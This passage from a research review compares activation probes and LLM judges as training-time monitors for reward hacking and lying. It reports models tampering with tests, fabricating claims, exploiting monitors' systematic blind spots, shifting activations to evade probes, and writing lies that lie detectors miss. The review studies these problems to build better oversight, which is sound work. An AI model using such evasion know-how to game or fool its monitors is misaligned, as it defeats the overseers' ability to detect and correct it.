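| Task | Probe, unrelated examples | LLM judge | Probe, the task's own hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Medical | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Biographies | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Having labelled examples of the actual hack mattered far more than the choice between activations and text. But to get those examples, Wong and colleagues had to let several models learn to hack, and a developer who could already label the hacks might not need a probe.

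### Penalties in the coding task

All ten coding runs without a monitor ended in hacking, as did most runs with a penalty from the probe or the standard judge. Models trained with the probe solved a slightly smaller share of problems honestly than the original model did, while those trained with the judge solved a slightly larger share.

One reason is that, by the earlier estimate, the standard penalty of 3 was too small to offset the expected reward from tampering when the probe was the monitor. The table gives the same estimate for each monitor, based on its error rates before training.

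| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Other answers flagged | Average reward, hack | Average reward, honest attempt | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 10% flipped | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 | Equal to or better than probe and judge |
| True labels, 30% flipped | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 | Equal to or better than probe and judge |
| Probe, unrelated examples | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 | Most runs hack |
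| Qwen3-235B judge | 67% | 4% | 1.48 | 1.45 | Most runs hack; 12.7% of problems solved |
| GLM 5.1 judge | 67% | 4% | 1.49 | 1.42 | Less hacking; 19.4% of problems solved |
| Probe, the task's own hacks | 92% | 6% | 0.74 | 1.38 | No hacking in three repeated runs |

Under the two judges, the estimated reward gained from hacking roughly equalled the reward lost. But this estimate doesn't explain all the results in the table. Under the labels with 30% errors, hacking was estimated to gain far more reward than it lost, yet these labels suppressed it at least as well as the probe and the standard judge did. The two judges also had almost identical error rates before training but different results after it.

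Two monitors with the same accuracy before training can affect training differently, depending on whether their errors follow a pattern. Suppose each misses 10% of hacks. If the misses are random, every kind of hack earns an average reward of 0.80, and the model gains nothing by switching from one kind to another. If the missed hacks are all of one recognisable kind, that kind earns 3.50 every time. GRPO then makes it more common, and soon the monitor misses most hacks.

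Wong and colleagues found that the probe and the judge both made systematic errors and that the model learned to exploit them during training. With the probe, the model first produced more of the hacks that the probe already missed, and its activations shifted only after hacking had become dominant. The standard judge's accuracy fell by 43 points over three of its runs. The accuracy of three other judges fell by 30 to 34 points on the answers from those runs, although the model had never trained against them. A second judge is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, at least when both use the same instructions.

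More capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training, which would explain GLM 5.1's better result. Letting the judge reason before scoring improved Qwen3-235B's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM 5.1's.

Wu and Tang's Advantage Modification got much better results from a direction in the same model, Qwen3-4B. But it used a different penalty and a different set of programming problems, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

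### Did a probe ever beat true labels?

In the December 2025 version, the probe and a penalty based on the exact true labels both kept hacking near zero. The probe outdid the labels only when 10% random errors were added to them. Hacking averaged 15% across the three runs with these degraded labels, but one run learned to hack and the difference comes from that run alone.

That early probe was also trained on answers from models that had already learned to hack, and its AUROC was 0.99. The result did not hold for the newer probes trained on unrelated examples, which did worse than degraded labels.

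Probes trained on the task's own hacks can also drift. In the newest version, Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty. No hacking occurred, and the probe's scores didn't drift. They then tried seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training problems. The penalty still suppressed hacking, but the trained model's activations scored 0.32 lower on average than the original model's on the same text, a drift at least as large as with the unrelated probe. The probe avoided drift only on the runs that had supplied its training data, and few developers could afford to run large-scale training twice to get such a probe.

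According to an appendix, these runs used problems of medium difficulty, some of which were also used to train the probe. Later results show that easier problems reduce hacking even without a monitor, so the probe may not account for all of the reduction in these runs.

### How much the penalty reveals

A monitor must affect the reward enough to make hacking unprofitable, but its effect on the reward is also what allows training to find the monitor's errors. Wong and colleagues describe this as the learning signal that a monitor leaks. They measure it as the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before hacking emerges:

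dominance = average of |penalty| / (|format reward| + |correctness reward|)

They varied it in three ways. They multiplied the penalty by 0.5, 1 or 2, set thresholds meant to give 1%, 5% or 10% false positives, and changed how the score entered training. The last of these makes the idea of a leak easiest to see. Take two hacks that the probe scores at 0.70 and 0.65, both above a threshold of 0.48:

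| Intervention | Effect on the two hacks | What training can reinforce |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3 times the score | The second earns 0.15 more | Any small reduction in the score |
| Penalty of 3 above the threshold | Both lose 3 | Only answers below the threshold |
| Leaving flagged answers out | Neither enters the update | Only answers below the threshold, with no push away from flagged ones |

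A proportional penalty shrinks with each small drop in an answer's score, so training can lower the score gradually. The other two interventions give no credit for a lower score until it falls below the threshold.

Monitors that dominated the reward more suppressed hacking better (a correlation of −0.65 between dominance and the measure of hacking). Rarely applied penalties failed, as the low-weight ones did, without the model needing to evade the monitor first. Greater dominance also went with larger downward drift in the probe's scores, but that correlation was only −0.24. Dominance accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking and 6% of the variation in drift, so the evidence that more signal suppresses hacking is considerably stronger than the evidence that it encourages evasion. The evidence on drift also comes from probes alone, because the judges' dominance varied too little for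 a similar analysis.

The most heavily penalised runs clearly show evasion. In the proportional runs that collapsed into wrong answers, the probe's scores drifted by −0.62 on average. Of the study's 670 training runs, 12 degenerated, all on the coding task.

A monitor can also prevent hacking and still become less accurate. In one run, the probe had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60% of answers. The model never learned to hack, so every flag was a false alarm. By step 400, the flags had almost disappeared and the activations had drifted by −0.2. Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on hacks from other models. It had caught 89% of them before this run, but only 48% on the trained model's activations. This loss would not have been visible in the model's answers during training.

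### Leaving flagged answers out

Screening, which drops flagged answers from the update, prevented drift entirely in the probe runs. In some of these runs, the model still learned to hack, through answers the probe had missed from the beginning. With the judge, screening worked no better than a penalty.

Four of ten runs screened with true labels still hacked, even though screening removes every successful hack from the update, because it does not penalize hacks and leaves in other answers that replace the tests. An answer counts as a hack only if it replaces the tests and also fails the real ones, so one that replaces the tests but solves the problem stays in the update with its full reward. Failed attempts to replace the tests stay in too. Training can thus reinforce the habit of replacing the tests, which then produces hacks whenever a problem is too hard.

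The December 2025 version already contained a hint of this. Hacking rose slightly, to 0.9%, under screening with true labels, and was roughly zero under a penalty. Those runs lasted half as long.

When the monitor wrongly flags a good answer, a penalty pushes the model away from that answer, while screening only discards it. In the December runs, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties, after adjusting for the monitor's accuracy. But four screening runs started hacking, compared with one penalty run.

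### Easier problems

Hacking also depends on how often honest work earns a reward. Wong and colleagues replaced their usual coding problems, of which the model could initially solve 20%, with an equally large set of which it could initially solve 49%. Models learned to hack in only 60% of the unmonitored runs on this set, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. The models also solved 4 percentage points more of the test problems after training. Wu and Tang's explanation of the rebound in tampering predicts this result.

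Wong and colleagues extended the unmonitored runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether the easier problems had only delayed the hacking. Hacking and performance hardly changed.

### The redesigned monitors

Wong and colleagues applied these findings to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced the hardest training problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge and used the probe for screening instead of as a penalty. The table compares the results with those from training with the loophole and no monitor.

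| Task | Monitor | Hacking, original penalty | Hacking, redesigned | Performance, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Medical | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points | No loss |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points | 1.36 (1.46 unmonitored) |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points | 1.25 (1.46 unmonitored) |

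In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, Wong and colleagues wrote that their design changes reduced hacking rates from 70–100% to 0%. They removed this claim from the newest abstract and wrote instead that some interventions brought hacking down to its level before training. This fits the table better, since the 22-point fall in the medical task is too small to be a fall from 70% to 0%. The older figures probably measured the share of runs that hacked rather than the share of answers.

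The probe's success on the medical task is surprising because its AUROC was only 0.65. At the lower threshold, it caught 75% of sycophantic answers but also flagged 48% of acceptable ones. Screening still works with such a probe because answers that pass keep their rewards, and a sycophantic answer is about half as likely to pass as an acceptable one.

The biography probe failed because it missed the fabrications that reinforcement learning produced. It caught 68% of the hallucinations in its training data but only about 30% of the hacks as they became dominant. The easier data and the switch to screening even made its results slightly worse. The judge worked only with both the lower threshold and the more capable model.

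The individual scores measure the quality of the biographies. The first column is the number of claims divided by 15, and the second is the share of claims that Wikipedia supported.

| Training | Number of claims | Claims supported | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Original probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
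| Redesigned probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Redesigned judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The unmonitored model made about 14 claims per biography, and Wikipedia supported only one or two of them. The redesigned judge stopped this, but only 32% of the remaining claims had support, compared with 49% after training without the loophole. An answer counts as a hack only if fewer than 20% of its claims have support and it scores above 0.70 for number of claims. A model can therefore stop hacking by this definition even if most of its claims are unsupported. The overall performance score is also flawed because it adds up the separate scores and is highest for the model that invents the most.

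### Using a direction to separate gradients

A direction can also affect which parameters learn the unwanted behaviour. The idea comes from gradient routing, which gives the model a separate set of parameters to hold that behaviour. During training, updates from examples labelled as bad go to this set, and the developer deletes it before releasing the model. Earlier work with labelled examples suppressed the behaviour almost completely, even when many labels were missing.

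One researcher with a single graphics card tried replacing the labels with a direction in the model's activations, using a scaled-down version of the coding task. The direction was the average difference in activations between about 20 cheating and 20 honest solutions, and it was not accurate enough to sort the model's own answers. No direction built this way scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks caught. A direction fitted to the true labels scored 0.69.

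The researcher then used the direction only to set the starting values of two sets of parameters, hoping that hacking would come to depend on just one of them. The trained model hacked on 52.9% of test problems. Deleting the set meant for hacking reduced this to 19.5%, and the model then solved 17.2% of the problems.

The control experiment makes the result look much weaker. With the direction reversed, the model after deletion still hacked on 22% of problems and solved 15%. The tests used only 32 problems, so a difference of 2.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Much of the suppression may come from deleting half of the trained parameters, regardless of which behaviour they were meant to hold.

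In an earlier, simplified setup, the direction eliminated hacking, but this result turned out to be meaningless. The researcher had added ready-made hacks to the training data, and the direction could separate these from the model's own answers without detecting cheating. A direction contrasting vampires with werewolves also eliminated hacking.

### A probe and a judge in supervised fine-tuning

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, compared an activation-based signal with a judge in supervised fine-tuning. They wanted to preserve a model's safety when someone fine-tunes it on harmful examples. In their method, a risk score s between 0 and 1 sets the balance between learning the examples and staying close to the original model:

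loss = (1 − β) · L_LM + β · KL, with β = 0.1 + 0.8 · s

A harmful example with a risk of 1 gets a weight of 0.1 on the text to be learned and 0.9 on the KL term. The weights are reversed for a harmless example with a risk of 0.

The activation-based version reads the original model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it writes anything, and a linear probe turns them into the risk score. The other version asks an LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, to rate answers for harmfulness. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples and then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests:

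| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Probe sets β | Judge sets β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.9% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.0% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.1% | 10.1% | 10.2% |

The probe and the LLM judge differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Both ranked answers much as human raters did, with rank correlations of 0.95 for the probe and 0.99 for the judge. The judge added 17.5% to training time, while the probe added no measurable time. When Goel and colleagues stored the original model's outputs in advance, the judge version needed 5% more memory than ordinary fine-tuning, and the probe version needed 25% more.

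However, this test was unlikely to show a difference between the probe and the judge, because every training example was harmful and any signal that recognised harm would have kept β near 0.9 throughout. When Goel and colleagues fixed the weight on the KL term at 0.9 and used no probe or judge, harmful compliance was 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B, about the same as with either signal.

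The probe was also safe from the evasion seen in reinforcement learning, because it read a frozen copy of the model on fixed prompts.

Mixed data provide a better test because the signal has to distinguish harmful examples from ordinary ones. When 1% to 9% of the examples were harmful and the rest were ordinary instructions, harmful compliance was 1–9% with the adaptive method, 3–12% with a fixed-constraint method, and 63–95% with ordinary fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues do not report these results separately for the probe and the judge, so it is unclear which signal better identifies harmful examples.

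## When does the model learn to satisfy the detector instead of changing its behaviour?

A model tends to learn to evade the detector when it can find bad answers that the detector misses, those answers receive more reward than good ones, and training does little to keep the model close to its starting point. In the most detailed experiment on this, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers at one lie detector threshold and 93% at another.

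### Two ways to lower the score

Suppose a model still writes the hoax article about *Tyrannosaurus rex* after training, but its dishonesty score has fallen. The wording may have changed, so that the article now contains some hedges or a justification and the detector no longer classifies it as dishonest. Or the wording may be the same, but the model's activations on it have moved to where the detector gives a low score. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study presented at ICML 2026, calls the first outcome an obfuscated policy and the second obfuscated activations. One can tell them apart by running the new article through the original model. If the score is low there too, the wording explains the drop, and if it is high, the activations have moved.

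Which outcome training encourages depends on whose activations the detector reads and how the score enters training:

| Training signal | Does new wording pay? | Do new activations pay if the wording stays the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from a frozen copy, or from a reward model that reads only text | Yes | No |
| Reward from the policy's own activations | Yes | Yes, but the update does not aim for this |
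| Loss differentiated through the probe, on fixed text | No | Yes, directly |
| Loss differentiated through the probe, on the model's own text | Yes, indirectly | Yes, directly |

The second row follows from the policy gradient, which reinforces whole answers and does not include the derivative of the probe's score. *The Obfuscation Atlas* supports this with experiments on a coding task. Activations drifted during reinforcement learning whether or not the reward included a probe penalty, and the penalty itself encouraged only new wording. Heavier penalties were associated with more drift in the Qwen3-4B benchmark, but only weakly. The frozen probes that failed on Mistral and Llama illustrate the last row, since the activations shifted while the harmful answers continued.

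A KL penalty compares output probabilities, so it limits changes in wording but affects activations only indirectly. Other researchers have set out to defeat monitors by directly rewarding harmful output. Their work shows that evasion is possible but provides little evidence of how often ordinary training produces it.

### Labelling with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied a developer with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a deceptive answer to a truthful one unless they notice the deception, which expensive labellers always do. The developer pays the expensive labellers to check a small sample, trains a lie detector on the results, and then sends the expensive labellers only the answers the detector flags.

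DolusChat is a dataset of 65,000 simulated conversations written by commercial language models. Each has background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. An answer counts as deceptive if the background facts directly contradict it. In one example, a log shows that an app recommended unsuitable content to children on 1 September, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it and mentions that usage is up by 12%.

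The detector is a logistic regression on the middle-layer activation of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the answer. Cundy and Gleave fitted it on 5% of the dataset, kept another 5% for testing, and used the remaining 58,500 conversations for training. On these the detector had an AUROC of 0.993. They could vary the detection rate (the share of lies it flags) from about 35% to 99.8% by moving the threshold, but rates above 99% meant flagging more than 10% of truthful answers.

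Cundy and Gleave assigned a reward of +2 to an undetected lie, +1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. To imitate inconsistent labellers, they drew the preferred answer in each pair at random, using the logistic formula from the first section. The probability of preferring the lie is σ(2 − 1), or 73%, if the detector missed it, and σ(−1 − 1), or 12%, if the detector caught it. The paper gives the second figure as 5%, which must be a slip, because in their summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), the truth is preferred to a detected lie 88% of the time.

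The slip affects one comparison in the paper, an estimate of how often a model would lie if it simply matched the labels. With the corrected figure, this rate falls from 73% when the detector catches nothing to 23% at a detection rate of 82%, and to 12% when it catches everything.

Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned Llama on the preferred answers to make a reference model. They then trained one set of models with DPO on the labelled pairs, and another with GRPO against a reward model fitted to the same pairs. They did not use the lie detector after the labelling. The reward model takes only the text as input, so a policy could gain nothing by changing its own activations, and any evasion had to come through the wording. GPT-4o then classified the trained models' answers as truthful or deceptive, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

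With GRPO, models switched sharply from mostly honest to mostly lying as the detection rate fell. At rates above 90%, the models were mostly honest, and one trained at 95% lied in 8% of its answers. At rates below about 70%, most models lied in more than 85% of their answers, nearly always without triggering the detector. Cundy and Gleave put the switch at different rates between 60% and 75% in different parts of the paper. With DPO, lying increased gradually, from fewer than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates (15% in one run at 82%) to as many as 65% when the detector missed most lies.

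Before this training, Llama lied in 22% of its answers on these conversations. Sometimes the background facts said that someone was forcing the assistant to lie, and sometimes the lie was trivial. The deception rate after DPO was just under 25%, so the model didn't learn to deceive, but the detector didn't make it more honest either.

### Why the models lied when truth paid better

If the detector catches a share q of lies, a lie earns on average

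q · (−1) + (1 − q) · 2 = 2 − 3q

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, which is more than the expected reward for lying once the detection rate q exceeds one third. Even the lowest detection rate in the experiments, about 35%, was slightly above this threshold.

| Detection rate | Average reward for a lie | Reward for the truth | Lies after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.95 | 1 | About 85% |
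| 57% | 0.29 | 1 | 93% |
| 95% | −0.85 | 1 | 8% |

With q at 57%, a model that told lies like those in the dataset would have earned 0.29 per answer, compared with 1 for telling the truth. The model still lied because q is an average over the dataset's lies, and it was free to write different ones, which would earn 2 each if they always escaped detection.

The detector could miss lies because it relied partly on wording. In one conversation, the model curates a virtual museum and knows that an exhibit about a company's environmental record is fabricated. A visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's efforts. The lie in the dataset says that third-party audits have verified them, and the detector gave it a lie probability of 0.99999. Cundy and Gleave wrote another lie by hand, using words common in truthful answers, such as "unfortunately" and "currently", and it scored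 0.07. A GRPO-trained model answered that the exhibit used verified data and needed no further verification, which scored 0.12. Another of its answers was more evasive and scored 0.0006. The threshold that catches 80% of the dataset's lies is 0.999, so the detector would miss all three of these answers.

To find these lies, the policy needs the reward model to recognise them. A reward model that is unsure about a lie should give it 2 minus three times the probability of detection, so lying pays only where that probability is below one third. Cundy and Gleave measured how well one reward model, fitted directly to the values 2, 1 and −1, recognised undetected lies. From their figures one can estimate how many detected lies the reward model could mistake for undetected ones before lying stopped paying:

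| Detection rate | Undetected lies recognised | Detected lies it could mistake before lying stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | About 70% | 23% |
| 70% | About 55% | 12% |
| 88% | About 35% | 2% |

When the detector caught 60% of lies, the reward model correctly identified about 80% of those as detected. If it classified the rest as undetected, its error rate was 20%, just low enough to leave an incentive to lie. When the detector catches 88% of lies, undetected lies are so rare that misclassifying one detected lie in forty is enough to remove that incentive.

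Cundy and Gleave report that as the detection rate falls from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies recognised rises only from 35% to 55%, yet the share of lies in the policy's answers jumps from about 25% to about 90%. They doubt that the reward model's accuracy alone could cause this. But it may, because a policy that maximises reward moves towards whichever kind of answer gets more reward, rather than lying in proportion to the reward model's accuracy. A small change around the point where lies and honest answers get equal reward can therefore reverse its behaviour.

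GRPO's normalisation probably pushes in the same direction. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight are truthful and earn 1 each. The eighth has an advantage of +2.65 if it is an undetected lie and −2.65 if it is a detected one. The detected lie loses twice as much reward as the undetected one gains, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the two updates equally large. While lies are rare, training therefore encourages them whenever the detection rate is below one half, whereas without this division the threshold would be one third.

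### Detection rate, KL penalty and exploration

A high detection rate lowers the average reward for lying and leaves the reward model few examples of successful lies to learn from. The second effect depends on the reward model learning slowly. When the reward model was fitted directly to the three values, which makes it learn faster from the same data, GRPO models became honest only at detection rates above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the usual reward model. Cundy and Gleave expect larger reward models to need fewer examples too, which would raise the detection rate a developer has to reach.

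The KL penalty mattered most at moderate detection rates. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that at a detection rate of about 68%, raising the penalty's coefficient β from 0 to 0.5 cut deception from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. With β below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With β at 0.001, every answer followed one template, which opened with "Initial reports suggest" and filled in a few phrases from the background facts.

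The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, from the first section, predicts such an effect. An undetected lie earns a reward 1 higher than the truth, so the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of telling one by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5. If the reference model tells such lies 1% of the time, the best policy tells them more than 99% of the time at β = 0.1 and 7% at β = 0.5. The penalty only helps because the reference model is mostly honest, and it would preserve the lies of a dishonest one. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that large developers could use such strong penalties, since recent training of reasoning models uses smaller and smaller ones.

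At a detection rate of about 91%, β made much less difference to GRPO. It made no difference to DPO, whose models lied in fewer than 10% of answers at every value of β tested with a similar detector.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap between GRPO and DPO to exploration. GRPO samples eight answers to each prompt and learns which one the reward model scores highest. DPO sees one fixed pair per prompt, so it can learn that labellers often prefer lies but has little chance to learn which lies escape detection. This is plausible, but no experiment isolates the effect of exploration. Their DPO also differed from GRPO in including a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, and in having no separate reward model to exploit. Running DPO on fresh answers from the policy, labelled by the same reward model, would be a cleaner test.

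#### What the detector saves

A detector is worth using only if it works better than applying the same expensive labels to randomly chosen answers. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies. Finding 300 lies to train a detector takes about 3,000 expensive labels. If the detector then catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of truthful answers, checking the flagged answers takes another 15,000. The average reward for a lie is then −0.4. If the developer instead uses all 18,000 labels on random checks, they find only 15% of lies and the average reward for a lie is 1.55, which is higher than the reward for a truthful answer. (The paper gives 1.475, which doesn't match its formula.) When half the answers are lies, as in DolusChat, random checks would also be enough to make the reward for truthful answers higher, so the detector is less useful. The calculation assumes that the model does not learn to evade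 the detector.

Cundy and Gleave also tried rejecting every flagged answer without checking it, which saves about 48,600 expensive labels at a detection rate of 80%. The results were similar up to a detection rate of 90%. Above that, deception seemed to rise again, perhaps because the false alarms taught the reward model more about what the detector flags.

#### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with model size between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* with models of up to 405 billion parameters. At a detection rate of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. Larger models make better detectors, but they also make better reward models, which could exploit the detector's mistakes.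 On DolusChat, the improvement in detectors evidently had the stronger effect. Again, rejecting flagged answers without a check worked about as well as checking them, and this time the result held at high detection rates, where false alarms stayed rare.

Even so, a 14% rate of lying is high when the detector catches 99% of the lies in the dataset. It is also higher than the 8% Cundy and Gleave found on a much smaller model with a detector that caught 95%, so the absolute rates must depend on the setup. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that DolusChat is somewhat contrived, because the background facts always expose the lie and a monitor that reads the text would outperform the probe.

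### A correctness probe as the reward

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the detector only influenced the labels. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a course project by two Stanford students, used a probe as the entire reward. The project concerns correct arithmetic rather than safety, and its model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is tiny, but a short program can check every answer.

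The task is to combine three or four given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The probe uses the activation at the end of the model's reasoning, before the answer, to predict whether the answer will be correct, and its AUROC was 0.98. Yeung and Ramaswamy then did two runs of 100 reinforcement learning steps with the probe's score as the reward. One run started from a model already trained on the task by reinforcement learning with true correctness as the reward, and the other from a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

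| Starting model | Probe score in training | Correct in training | Correct in the final test (first answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | 0.45 → 0.99 | 57% → 32% | 55% → 24% |
| After fine-tuning only | 0.47 → 0.99 | 30% → 17% | 29% → 7% |

The students' headline loss of 25 percentage points is the fall during training in the first run. The loss on the final test was 31 points. The probe score and the accuracy stayed close for about 30 steps in the first run but diverged almost at once in the second. The probe came from the first model's activations, which may be why its score stayed close to the accuracy for longer in that run.

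The models had learned to write in a style that the probe associated with correct answers. The students counted how many kinds of stock phrase, such as "let me", "step by step" and "verified", each answer contained. In the model trained on true correctness, 15% of answers contained at least three kinds, and these answers were somewhat more likely to be right. In the second probe-trained model, every answer contained at least three, and the phrases were no longer associated with correctness. One answer proposed (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84, when the target was 25.

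Under the earlier distinction, this is a change of wording. The students also looked for a change inside the model. Before the probe training, adding the probe's direction to the activations affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction did. Afterwards, at one of three strengths, it raised accuracy by 8 points more than a random direction did. With fewer than 100 test cases, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

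The same probe was useful when the model did not train on its score. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Answering only the half of the problems on which the probe was most confident gave 98% accuracy. Selection works because the model that produced the candidates was not trained to write in the style the probe scores highly, so that style still correlates with correctness. Training on the score removes that correlation by rewarding the style itself.

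The students also found two ways to use the probe in training without a collapse. One multiplied the probe's score by the true reward, so that a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. The other used the probe to select four of eight answers to train on, then rewarded those four according to whether they were correct. Neither method reliably improved on training with the true reward alone, and both need a way to check answers, which developers who turn to a probe often lack.

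### Reward models have the same problem

Evasion through wording isn't peculiar to probes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, documented the same pattern for reward models trained on preference labels. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller ones on its labels, and optimised against those. The score on the smaller model kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they found that the true score R follows

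R = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at exp(a/b), which is 2.7 times as far. A policy that overshoots the best distance by that factor has lost everything it gained, though its score on the smaller reward model may look excellent.

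DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the true score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), adds that performance can begin to decline before one pass over the data is complete. DPO's good results on DolusChat therefore don't show that it would avoid the problem with other detectors and datasets.

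More labels help, but with diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%. Their theory also implies that the distance a policy can safely move from its starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. They tested this by selecting and reweighting answers, without training a policy.

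Written grading criteria, or rubrics, fail in a similar way. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained on rubric scores for medical questions. Its score on a separate, harder medical test peaked at 31.2% at about step 240. By step 600, that score had fallen to about 28%, while the rubric score had risen to 72%.

An inaccurate signal does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. Optimising this reward does no harm because it still ranks the answers correctly. Errors do harm when they favour answers that the policy can learn to write. The lie detector made errors of this kind by favouring certain words, and the correctness probe by favouring confident phrases. Reward models and LLM judges do the same when they favour particular styles. The judge in the Qwen3-4B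 benchmark lost accuracy in this way, although it did not use activations.

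## How well do the two kinds of signal generalise to new situations?

Neither kind of signal generalises reliably to situations unlike its training data, even when the model gains nothing by evading the signal. Lie-detection probes on models of 24 to 72 billion parameters averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. Llama 3 8B, whose safety training used labelled answers, refused 96% of harmful requests in its normal chat format, but only 59% when researchers left out a few formatting tokens.

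Generalisation can mean that a detector still distinguishes good answers from bad ones on new inputs, or that a trained model still behaves well on them. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO involve only the second kind. Training on a reward from a probe, a reward model or a judge involves both, because the detector's errors become errors in the reward. Nearly all the evidence on probes below comes from detectors applied to models that never trained against them, so it indicates how good the reward would be at the start of training, before any drift or evasion. Some of these tests use much larger models than the training experiments, most of which use models with at most 14 billion parameters.

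### Confounds in the fitting data

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples it is trained on. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie probes on conversations in which a user asks whether a statement is true. Before each conversation, a system prompt instructs the model either to tell the truth or to deceive, so every lie in these data follows an instruction to lie. The probes didn't receive the system prompt, but the activations they read can carry information about it, so a probe could do well just by detecting the instruction.

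The results on other lies fit this explanation. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC fell by 0.18 on a game in which the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. It fell by 0.49, to chance level, on multiple-choice questions that the model answered wrongly because the context was harmful. As the training data grew beyond about 560 conversations, the AUROC kept rising on familiar lies but declined slightly on unfamiliar ones.

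Syntax can also be a confound. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, cite earlier work in which linear probes failed when statements changed from affirmative to negated, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produced similar activations. A small example shows how badly this can go. Suppose a model stores the truth of a statement on one coordinate, and on a second coordinate stores a larger value whose sign flips when the statement contains "not". The difference of means on affirmative statements gives the direction (1, 2), and a high score should mean "true":

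| Statement | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 5 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The AUROC is 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones, although the first coordinate alone would classify all four correctly. If the fitting data contained equal numbers of each kind, the second coordinate would average to zero and the direction would be (1, 0).

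A similar reversal happens with real lies. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, the dataset Cundy and Gleave used, and tested them on Mistral 24B with four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark for lie detectors. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic probe at two depths. For comparison, the last column gives the AUROC of a probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

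| Kind of lie | 20% of the way through the model | 66% of the way | Fitted to the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity or trait | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer under harmful pressure | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous subject | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

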